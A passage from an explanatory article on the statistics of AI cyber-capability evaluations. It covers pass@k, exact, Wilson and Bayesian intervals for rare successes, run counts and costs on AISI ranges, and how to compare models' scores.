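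### Tasks that more runs unlock, and tasks that stay at zero

An agent that never solves a task in testing may be unable to solve it, or may have a small success rate that would produce a success given enough runs. A few attempts provide little evidence for distinguishing these cases. *CTFusion* (2026) tested agents on challenges from five live competitions with three attempts each. Averaged over prompts and scaffolds, GPT-4.1 solved 7.1% of the challenges, Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5.1%. The best combination of model and scaffold solved 9.7%, so every combination left more than 90% of the challenges unsolved. But a task with a 5% success rate would also go unsolved in three attempts 86% of the time. An attacker using the same models could probably have solved some unknown share of those challenges with more attempts.

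A suite's pass@k score is still rising at the last run only if some tasks have exactly one success. With the subset estimate of pass@k from N runs, a task with two or more successes scores 1 at both k = N − 1 and k = N, and a task with none scores 0 at both. A task with one success scores (N − 1)/N and then 1, a gain of 1/N. If evaluators make 16 runs on each of 40 tasks and four tasks have exactly one success, the last run adds an average of 4/16, or a quarter of a task, to the number solved.

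Wei and colleagues recommended that risk assessments increase the number of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. This is better than picking k by habit, but the score may rise again after leveling off. Model A in the three-task example gains only three points between k = 5 and k = 100, then another 18 by k = 1,000 as it begins to solve its hardest task. An evaluator who made 16 runs per task would have a 98% chance of seeing no success on that task and would see many on the other two, so the curve would appear to level off at two thirds.

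When a model rarely or never succeeds, reading its failed runs can help show why. In the gpt-oss tests, every model scored 0% on five simulated networks without hints, including o3, which was stronger than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with security knowledge. Across their tests, the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or abandoned promising approaches too early. Such errors can recur across runs and keep the success rate close to zero, but a better scaffold or a hint may remove them.

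Wei and colleagues tested a small change to repeated sampling, in which the model reads each failed run and rewrites the task instructions before trying again. On the InterCode test set, this solved more tasks than the same number of fresh attempts with the original instructions. The attempts are not independent, so the single-task formula does not apply to them, but the result shows that a model may be able to solve a task even if plain repetition fails. A larger token budget can also let a model solve such tasks, as it did for some of AISI's harder CTF tasks.

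Some scores of zero result from refusals. *CWE-bench* counts an attempt as failed if the model's provider declines the request, for instance because a safety filter blocks the task. A filter that blocks a task once may well block it every time, which makes the task look impossible for the model even though someone using the same model without the filter might solve it at the first attempt.

### When newer models close the gap

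The gap between pass@1 and pass@k is zero on a task the model never solves or always solves. For k = 10, the gap is largest at a success rate of about 23%, where pass@10 is 70 points higher than pass@1. As models improve, their success rates on a suite's tasks rise through this middle range one task after another. The gap between the two scores on the whole suite therefore widens at first, then closes as the suite saturates (the best models solve nearly every task).

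Cybench has gone most of the way through this process. The security company Alias Robotics tested its own models on 33 of the tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts captured the flag. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass et al., 2026) reports that the company's May 2025 model solved 6 tasks, its October 2025 model 14 and its January 2026 model 25. *CT0* (2026) reports 28 for a later model in the series and 27 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are mostly a vendor's figures for its own products, but GPT-5.5 scored nearly as high as the best of them. In about two years, the best scores rose from under 20% to above 80%, and the top two models are now one task apart.

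A suite can saturate at pass@3 even when models differ widely at pass@1. If one model solves each task 60% of the time and another 95% of the time, their pass@3 scores are 94% and 99.99%, so a 35-point gap at pass@1 shrinks to about 6 points. The Cybench results count only whether any of three attempts succeeded, so they can't show whether the leading models solve these tasks reliably or need all three tries. Pass@1 distinguishes models better on a suite of mostly easy tasks, but on a very hard suite, where every model's pass@1 is close to zero, differences may appear only at larger k.

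*CT0* dealt with the saturation by using the 40 Cybench tasks split into 171 guided subtasks, with one attempt at each and a small fixed budget. The strongest model it used for comparison scores 56.1%, which leaves room to measure progress. However, the new scores can't be added to the old series, because they measure subtasks solved in one attempt rather than whole challenges solved in three.

Results on simulated networks have changed even faster. No model in the 2025 gpt-oss tests solved one without hints, but in 2026 both Astra models solved the Zero Energy network in every completed run. The networks are different, so these results don't measure progress on a fixed test. In both cases, the observed pass@1 and pass@k are the same, at 0% for the unhinted 2025 runs and 100% for the completed 2026 runs.

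## How many runs a rare success needs

Evaluators who see 0 successes in 10 runs, or 12 successes in 12, need to know which success rates are consistent with that result and how many more runs would narrow the range.

The usual answer to the first question is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. Several methods give nearly the same interval when successes and failures are both plentiful, but the most familiar one becomes unreliable when there are few of either.

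### Why the textbook interval fails

The textbook interval assumes that the observed rate varies around the true rate in a normal (bell-shaped) curve:

c/N ± 1.96 × √( (c/N)(1 − c/N) / N )

For three successes in ten runs, this gives 30% plus or minus 28 points, or 2% to 58%. For one success in ten, the lower end is −9%, which is impossible. For no successes, the square root is zero, so the interval is 0% to 0% even after a single failed run, which would rule out any chance of the model succeeding.

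The formula estimates the noise from the observed rate, but the noise depends on the true rate. When the true rate is 2%, 82% of ten-run evaluations have no successes and produce an interval from 0% to 0%, so the nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only about 18% of the time. Similarly, 12 successes in 12 runs give an interval from 100% to 100%.

Textbooks usually advise using the formula only with at least five or ten expected successes and as many failures. At a success rate of 1%, that means 500 to 1,000 runs.

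### Intervals that work with few successes

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the exact interval in 1934. It uses binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. If c successes are observed, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the success rate at which c or fewer successes would have a 2.5% probability. The lower limit is the rate at which c or more successes would have that probability.

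For no successes in ten runs, the lower limit is 0% and the upper limit is 31%, the solution to (1 − p)^10 = 0.025. For three successes in ten, the interval is 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below 7%, three or more successes would be very unlikely, and if it were above 65%, three or fewer would be. The exact interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Because the number of successes must be a whole number, meeting this guarantee often makes the interval wider than it needs to be.

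Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but calculates the noise from each candidate value of p. It includes every p that satisfies

|c/N − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / N )

With no successes, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.84/(N + 3.84), or 28% for ten runs. Wilson intervals are shorter than exact ones and cover the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but they can do worse at particular rates. For example, if the true rate is 1.7% and the evaluator makes ten runs, the Wilson interval for a single success starts at 1.8%. The interval therefore includes the true rate only when every run fails, which happens 84% of the time. Coverage drops similarly with larger samples when the true rate is about 0.18/N, so the exact interval is safer for claims about rare successes.

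A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. The prior is usually a beta distribution, with parameters *a* and *b*, because it is easy to update. After *c* successes in *N* runs, the updated distribution is also a beta distribution, with parameters *a* + *c* and *b* + *N* − *c*. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* successes and *b* failures to the data. With *a* = *b* = 1, every success rate is equally plausible at the start. If ten runs then all fail, there is a 95% probability that the success rate lies between 0.2% and 28%. A confidence interval doesn't support that kind of statement, because its 95% describes how often the method's intervals would contain the true rate over many experiments.

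| Result | Textbook | Exact | Wilson | Beta (a = b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 40% | 2% to 41% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 75% to 99.8% |

With only a dozen runs, the Bayesian answer can depend heavily on the prior. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Someone who agreed might have chosen a prior worth one success in 20 runs (a = 1, b = 19). After GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, their average estimate of its success rate would be 13/32, or 41%. Starting from a = b = 1, it would be 13/14, or 93%. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian interval should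 therefore state the prior, and preferably the count, so that readers can apply their own prior.

### What no success in N runs leaves open

After a series of failures, the evaluator usually wants only an upper limit, so the whole 5% can go at that end. The limit is then the success rate at which N failures in a row would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

If all N runs fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate p satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 3% after 100 failed runs and about 1% after 300. For ten runs, the rule gives 30%, slightly above the exact limit of 26%.

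The exact 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limit after no successes is about 3.7/N. Both this limit and the one-sided limit are valid, but the reader needs to know which one the evaluator used. The one-sided limit rises to about 4.7/N after one success and 6.3/N after two.

Limits on the success rate also give limits on pass@k for the same task, because pass@k always rises with p. If all N runs fail, the upper limit on pass@k is

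1 − 0.05^(k/N)

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 used k = 12 and N = 16. If the model failed a CTF task in all 16 runs, its estimated pass@12 was 0, but the upper limit is 89%, so a model that usually solves the task within 12 attempts could still have failed every run. When k equals N and every run fails, the limit is 95% whatever the number of runs. It takes 285 failed runs to lower the limit on pass@10 to 10%.

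### Seeing a success, ruling out a rate and measuring one

How many runs are enough depends on what the evaluator wants to establish. The table gives the number needed for a single task.

| True success rate | Runs for a 50% chance of seeing a success | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a success | Runs to measure the rate to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 900 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 1,900 |
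| 2% | 35 | 149 | 4,900 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 99,900 |

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something at all needs to see one success. The chance of seeing at least one in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and setting this to 95% gives

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to the next whole number. Ten runs offer a 95% chance of a success only if the true rate is at least 26%.

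If a model succeeds in at least 1% of runs, 299 runs have at least a 95% chance of including a success. An evaluator who sees no successes in 299 runs can therefore rule out a success rate of 1% or more at the 95% confidence level.

This plan can easily fail even when the true rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 78% chance of at least one success in 299 runs, and the evaluator then can't rule out a rate of 1%. The true rate would have to be about 0.07% for there to be an 80% chance of no successes in 299 runs. More runs can help after a success, because one success in 473 runs, or two in 628, also gives a one-sided upper limit of 1%.

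But these limits hold only if the evaluator chooses the number of runs in advance. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 runs and extends the test to 473 whenever exactly one succeeds. A model with a true rate of 1% would then pass as having a rate below 1% about 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%, because the extension gives it a second chance to pass.

Measuring a success rate takes far more runs than seeing one success. The standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing this by p gives the relative standard error, the typical error as a fraction of the rate itself:

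√( (1 − p) / (pN) )

For rare successes, the relative standard error of the estimated success rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of successes. A relative standard error of 10%, used in the table's last column, therefore requires about 100 successes. At a true rate of 1%, that takes 9,900 runs, and the 95% interval is still about 0.8% to 1.2%. With 299 runs, the evaluator would expect three successes and have a relative standard error of 58%. If exactly three runs succeeded, the exact 95% interval would be 0.2% to 2.9%. That may be enough to show that the capability exists, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often an attacker would succeed.

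An evaluator doesn't know p in advance, so they can't use the table to decide how many runs to plan. They can instead keep going until a fixed number of runs have succeeded. Stopping at the hundredth success gives a relative standard error of about 10% or less for any success rate, although a low rate makes the test very long.

Stopping at the first success and reporting one divided by the number of runs overestimates the success rate on average. When the true rate is 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, because early successes produce very high estimates. If testing stops at the c-th success, after N runs in total, (c − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate, provided c is at least 2.

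### How much AISI's counts establish

The following table gives exact intervals for AISI's results on its ranges. Cooling Tower is AISI's seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system.

| Range and model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, later checkpoint of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
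| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower, later checkpoint of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the two Mythos Preview results on The Last Ones came from different checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different times). Their intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, but determining whether two models differ takes a separate test. For GPT-5.5, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave two successes in ten, while Help Net Security later reported three in ten. That difference is small compared with the width of either interval.

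A few failed runs are also weak evidence that an earlier model could not succeed. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study by AISI, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. None of them can have finished The Last Ones, since AISI describes Mythos Preview as the first model to do so. If one of these models had failed all ten of its runs, its true success rate could still have been as high as 31%, which is about the rate observed for Mythos Preview. A true rate of 15% would produce no successes in 20% of ten-run samples and three or more in 18%. Counts of completed steps can narrow the range of plausible rates, because a model that never gets past the first few steps is unlikely to be close to finishing.

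The seven-model study also found that performance rose with the computing budget and showed no sign of levelling off. An upper limit on the success rate, calculated from ten failed runs, therefore applies only to the budget the evaluators allowed.

On Zero Energy, the results were lopsided enough that a dozen runs gave GPT-6.2 Astra an interval excluding success rates below 74% under the test conditions. That interval is still too wide to show that the model is reliable. At a 74% success rate, the model would succeed in three consecutive runs only about 40% of the time. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

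According to Mathur, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs. AISI excluded that run, so the reported result is 11 successes in 11 runs. Counting it as a failure would make the result 11 of 12 and widen the interval to 62–99.8%.

Excluding an interrupted run is reasonable if the interruption was unrelated to the model's performance. If the model's actions had crashed the range, or the run had reached its time limit, excluding it would inflate the success rate. Even random outages can cause some bias when failing runs take longer than successful ones, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. With one missing run, reporting both intervals is enough.

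GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, solved Zero Energy in none of its attempts, but the summary in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) doesn't give the number of attempts. If Sol failed 12 times, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, and its interval would end far below the start of GPT-6.2 Astra's. If it failed only three times, its success rate could be as high as 71%, and the two intervals would almost touch.

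These intervals cover only random variation between runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security notes that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Other conditions made the test easier. For example, an important Windows protection for login credentials was switched off, and nobody was monitoring the network for intruders. Making 300 runs instead of 12 would have narrowed the interval without changing any of these conditions.

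### What a larger sample would cost

The cost of a run on Zero Energy varies considerably. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, but its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the dollar figures are based on public API prices. They exclude the cost of the five months AISI spent building the range.

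The next table multiplies the GPT-6.2 Astra medians by the sample sizes from earlier.

| Runs | Purpose | Model cost | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | AISI's actual sample | $2,000 | 185 |
| 29 | See or rule out a 10% success rate | $4,900 | 450 |
| 59 | See or rule out a 5% rate | $9,900 | 910 |
| 299 | See or rule out a 1% rate | $50,000 | 4,600 |
| 2,995 | See or rule out a 0.1% rate | $503,000 | 46,000 |
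| 9,900 | Measure a 1% rate to within 10% | $1.7 million | 152,000 |

For GPT-6 Astra, 299 runs would cost about $128,000 and take about 12,700 machine-hours. All these totals are rough because they are based on AISI's medians, while a true total depends on the mean per run. If a few runs take much longer than the rest, the mean will be higher than the median.

The figures also come from models that solved the range every time, while an evaluator needs 299 runs for a model that rarely or never solves it. Failed runs may cost more, because they can continue until the budget is used up, whereas a successful run ends when the model reaches the goal. Ruling out a 1% success rate could therefore cost well over $50,000.

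Even so, $50,000 is not a large sum for a test that may influence whether a developer restricts a model. Finding the time may be harder. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release, from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). At 15.4 hours per run, one copy of the simulated network could have hosted about six consecutive runs in that time. Completing 299 runs would have taken about 50 copies running continuously in parallel.

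## The error on a benchmark score and on a comparison of models

The intervals in the previous section apply to a single task. A benchmark score averages over many tasks, so its random error comes from both the choice of tasks and the outcomes of the runs on each task.

Suppose a suite has m tasks and the evaluators make N runs on each. On a task with success rate p, the share of successful runs varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/N. The rates also differ from task to task. For a task picked at random the two variances add up, and averaging over m independently chosen tasks divides the total by m:

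variance of the score = (variance of p between tasks)/m + (mean of p(1 − p))/(mN)

More tasks shrink both terms, while more runs shrink only the second.

If half of a benchmark's 40 tasks have a success rate of 10% and the other half 90%, every rate lies 0.4 from the mean of 0.5, so the variance between tasks is 0.16. The variance of a single run, p(1 − p), is 0.09 on every task. With one run per task, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.25/40, or 7.9 percentage points. Ten runs per task reduce it only to 6.5 points.

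These figures apply if the 40 tasks represent a wider class, such as all the web-hacking puzzles that evaluators might have picked. If evaluators want to know how well the model does on these 40 tasks alone, the choice of tasks causes no error, so the first term is zero.

| Standard error, in points | 1 run per task | 10 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks stand for a wider class | 7.9 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
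| The suite itself is the target | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0 |

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, calls the two targets generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy. It found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A developer who defines a danger threshold as a score on a particular suite needs benchmark accuracy. Anyone who wants to know what attackers could do with the model needs something closer to generalized accuracy. Even the larger error calculated for generalized accuracy may be too small, because the formula assumes that evaluators drew the tasks at random, when in practice they tend to pick tasks that are available and easy to grade.

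### More tasks or more runs

The suite's pass@1 and pass@2 give the size of each source of error. On a single task with success rate p, pass@2 minus pass@1 is (2p − p²) − p = p(1 − p), which is the variance of one attempt. The suite's scores are averages over tasks, so its pass@2 minus its pass@1 is the within-task part of the variance. The total variance is the average success rate times one minus that rate, and subtracting the within-task part from it leaves the part due to differences between tasks.

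Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@1 of 67.1% and a pass@4 of 79.2% on *CWE-bench*. The within-task variance equals pass@2 minus pass@1, and pass@2 can't be higher than pass@4, so this variance is at most 0.792 − 0.671 = 0.121. The total variance is 0.671 × 0.329 = 0.221. At least 45% of the variance of a single-run score therefore came from differences between tasks, which repeated runs would not remove.

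Two benchmarks with the same average score can differ in how much of their error comes from variation between runs and how much from variation between questions. NIST tested 22 language models on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. The models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the table questions, their results varied less between runs of the same question and more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore reduce the error more on the logic set, while extra questions would reduce it more on the table set.

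If a benchmark score is meant to estimate performance on a wider class of tasks and the number of runs is fixed, using the runs on new tasks is always at least as precise as repeating old ones. In the 40-task example, 400 runs give a standard error of 6.5 points with ten runs on each of 40 tasks, but 2.5 points with one run on each of 400 similar tasks.

But somebody has to build the tasks. If a new task costs as much as R runs, the most precise estimate for the money comes from making about

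N = √( R × (mean of p(1 − p)) / (variance of p between tasks) )

runs on each. For the example suite this is 0.75√R. If a task costs as much as 100 runs, seven or eight runs per task is about right. If tasks come free from a public collection, one run on each is best until the collection runs out. After that, or when the suite itself is the target, only repeats help. This is a rule for pass@1, since pass@k needs at least k runs on every task.

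On a very hard suite, where every task's success rate is below 2%, at least 98% of the variance of a single-run score comes from within-task chance, because the success rates can't differ by much. Repeating a task then improves the estimate of the average almost as much as adding a new one, at least for the first few runs. Adding tasks has the greatest advantage over repeating them on suites where the model nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

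### Why 400 runs are not 400 tasks

If an evaluator makes ten runs on each of 40 tasks, putting all 400 results into the textbook formula gives the wrong standard error. In the example, the formula gives 2.5 points, while the true standard error is 1.5 points for the suite itself and 6.5 for the wider class of tasks. A nominal 95% interval based on the formula would therefore cover the true average for the wider class only about 55% of the time.

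The mistake is to treat runs on one task as independent draws from the wider class of tasks. A model that captured a flag on its first attempt will probably capture it on its second, so the second attempt adds little information about other tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advised averaging the runs on each task first, then computing the standard error from the m task averages. In the example, this gives the correct standard error for the wider class, 6.5 points.

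OpenAI's bootstrap keeps the problems fixed, so it estimates the error only for that suite. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.2 system card that its intervals leave out some of the variation between problems. A reader who applies such an interval to hacking ability in general will be overconfident.

Tasks can also resemble one another. Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect. If V results come from each source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

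1 + (V − 1)ρ

Repeated runs are correlated because they share a task. In the example, the correlation ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so with ten runs per task the variance of the mean score is 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76 times what it would be if the runs were independent. The 400 runs therefore give about as much precision as 59 runs on separate tasks.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. With 100 problems from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide, but it contained the true score only 51% of the time, down from 99%. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software repositories. Even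 there, 40 tasks from two repositories gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random would.

Security suites also contain groups of related tasks. The 171 guided Cybench subtasks used in *CT0* come from 40 puzzles. If subtasks of the same puzzle were as correlated as Qiu's template variants (ρ = 0.74), the 171 subtasks would carry about as much information as 50 independent tasks. The true correlation could be much lower.

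Qiu also tested a correction that estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the interval to match. For pass@1, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs. For pass@16, coverage reached only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten, so evaluators should not assume that a correction that works for pass@1 also works for pass@k.

### Comparing two success counts

One checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and another finished it in six of ten. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, can show how easily luck could produce this difference. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6, in either direction, if the two checkpoints were equally good and the total stayed fixed at nine successes in 20 runs. This probability, called the p-value, is 0.37, and researchers usually want it below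 0.05 before they claim a difference.

With ten runs per checkpoint, only large differences are statistically significant. If one checkpoint succeeds three times, the other needs at least nine successes for the difference to be significant, or at least five if the first never succeeds. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, it would take 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

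A p-value of 0.37 does not show that the checkpoints are equally good. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that Fisher's test is conservative with small samples and recommends a Bayesian comparison. With a uniform prior on each checkpoint's success rate, there is a 90% probability that the one with six successes has the higher rate. This assumes that the two rates are independent, but two versions of one model probably have similar rates, and a prior that reflected this would give a less decisive answer. The 95% interval for the difference includes zero in any case.

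### OpenAI's pass-or-fail table

In OpenAI's range table for GPT-5.2, one success in 16 trials earns a PASS, which makes the verdict unreliable across a wide range of success rates. A model needs a success rate of at least 17% per trial to have a 95% chance of a PASS, and a rate below about 0.3% to have a 95% chance of a FAIL. Between those rates, two equally good models can get different verdicts up to half the time, and a model can pass while one that is twice as good fails. With success rates of 3% and 6%, this happens about 14% of the time.

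On the Financial Capital scenario, which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed and GPT-5.2 failed, Fisher's test would show a significant difference between the two models only if Codex-Max had succeeded in at least five trials. The other eight scenarios don't help distinguish the models, because the verdicts agree. A single disagreement is no evidence of a difference, since any disagreement has to favor one of the models. It would take six disagreements, all favoring the same model, to get the p-value below 0.05. OpenAI also notes that it had fixed two of the scenarios since the release of Codex-Max, but doesn't say whether it retested the older model on the fixed versions.

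There are other reasons to think that Codex-Max was the stronger model. It can keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It also scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.2 at pass@1 on OpenAI's 34 tasks from CVE-Bench, in which models must find and exploit known flaws in web applications. The change in the range table adds very little to this evidence.

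### Comparing models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, evaluators can subtract the scores task by task and average the differences. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. For N runs per model on each task,

variance of the difference = (variance of pA − pB between tasks)/m + (mean of pA(1 − pA) + mean of pB(1 − pB))/(mN)

Suppose Model A has the success rates from the 40-task example, 10% on the hard half of the tasks and 90% on the easy half. Model B's rates are 20% and 90%, so its average is 5 points higher.

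| Standard error of the difference, in points | 1 run per task | 10 runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring that the tasks are the same | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Paired by task | 7.4 | 2.4 |

With ten runs per task, the paired comparison can barely detect the 5-point lead, and the unpaired one cannot. Repeated runs did little to reduce the error on a single model's score, but they cut the paired error by two thirds, because most of the error left after pairing comes from chance variation between runs of the same task.

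The gain from pairing depends on how closely the two models' success rates correlate across tasks. In Miller's example, both models' rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then halves the variance due to tasks, from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller gives 1/9, but his formula subtracts twice the covariance, which is 1/24.) With 198 tasks, increasing the runs per task from one to ten lowers the smallest difference that evaluators would detect 80% of the time from about 13 points to about 7. With 40 tasks and the same assumptions, it falls from about 29 points to about 15.

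Pairing requires results for each task, which developers seldom publish. When a report gives only two averages, readers can use only the wider, unpaired error.

More tasks and runs also can't show whether a result would hold with another scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences. For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, this reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the models themselves, averaged over scaffolds, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by no more than about 0.10. The Cybench results hinted at this, as a fuller terminal helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o. Evaluators who want to rank models in general should therefore use some of their runs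 to test a second and third scaffold, but those making a claim about one system as deployed don't need to.

### Where the statistical advice conflicts

Miller, of Anthropic, recommended standard errors based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. He considered the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases and suggested that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. For questions that come in groups, he recommended standard errors that account for the grouping. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, these were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

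Few security suites have close to 1,000 tasks. Bowyer and colleagues tested methods for computing intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true scores. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the bell curve covered the true score only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also did poorly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well for a single score. For grouped questions or paired comparisons of models, only the Bayesian methods came close to the intended coverage at small sizes. Miller's correction for groups did not fix the bell-curve intervals, because it also relies on having many groups.

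These simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the true scores were drawn from the same prior that the Bayesian intervals assume. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated them with true scores that were mostly high or mostly low, Bayesian coverage was generally still no worse than that of the bell-curve intervals. Their coverage figures are averages over many true scores, so their preference for Wilson intervals over exact ones does not apply to claims about rare successes.

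*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents software for hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate every task, group of tasks and AI model together. Each task's estimate moves towards the average of similar tasks, and moves further when the task has few runs. As a simplified example, suppose the other tasks in a group suggest that success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4, which has a mean of 20%. A task with no successes in five runs then gets an estimate of 10%, and a task with no successes in 50 runs gets about 2%.

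Borrowing information across tasks gives more precise estimates from small samples, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It also gives a probability that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold, which is more useful than knowing only that it scored 24.9% against a limit of 25%. The estimates can be misleading if the tasks are less similar than the statistical model allows for. If one task is impossible because the agent lacks a tool, the method will still assign it some chance of success.

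The comparison table in the HiBayES guidance treats completely overlapping intervals as support for the claim that two models are equal, which looks unsafe for small samples. If one model succeeds in two of ten runs and another in three of ten, their intervals overlap almost completely, yet their true rates could easily be 10% and 50%.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. Stability is a good sign, but a method that relies heavily on its assumptions will also be stable when they are wrong.

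NIST takes a similar approach, using regression models to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. The regression models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but they require more assumptions, which NIST asks evaluators to disclose. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package called evalstats, still uses confidence intervals, although it acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies.

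All of these works recommend reporting uncertainty and accounting for related tasks. They differ over what to do when there are too few tasks for the normal approximation to be reliable, which is usually the case in cyber evaluation. For a single task, an exact or Wilson interval needs no elaborate model. For a suite of a few dozen tasks with a handful of runs on each, a hierarchical model is probably the best option, provided that evaluators publish the raw counts so that others can check how much the results depend on the model's assumptions.

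### A three-point lead on AISI's expert tasks

AISI's results on expert-level tasks show how much this affects a published ranking. Digital Watch reports average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, but gives neither error bars nor the number of expert tasks. These rates match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each. The task and attempt counts are a guess, but they allow a rough calculation.

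GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview would then be three runs out of 105. If the expert tasks are treated as a sample from a wider class, the standard error on GPT-5.5's score is between 4.4 points, if all the tasks are equally hard for it, and 9.9 points, if it always solves some and never solves the rest. The unpaired standard error of the difference between the two models is between 6 and 14 points, which is larger than the lead of 2.9 points.

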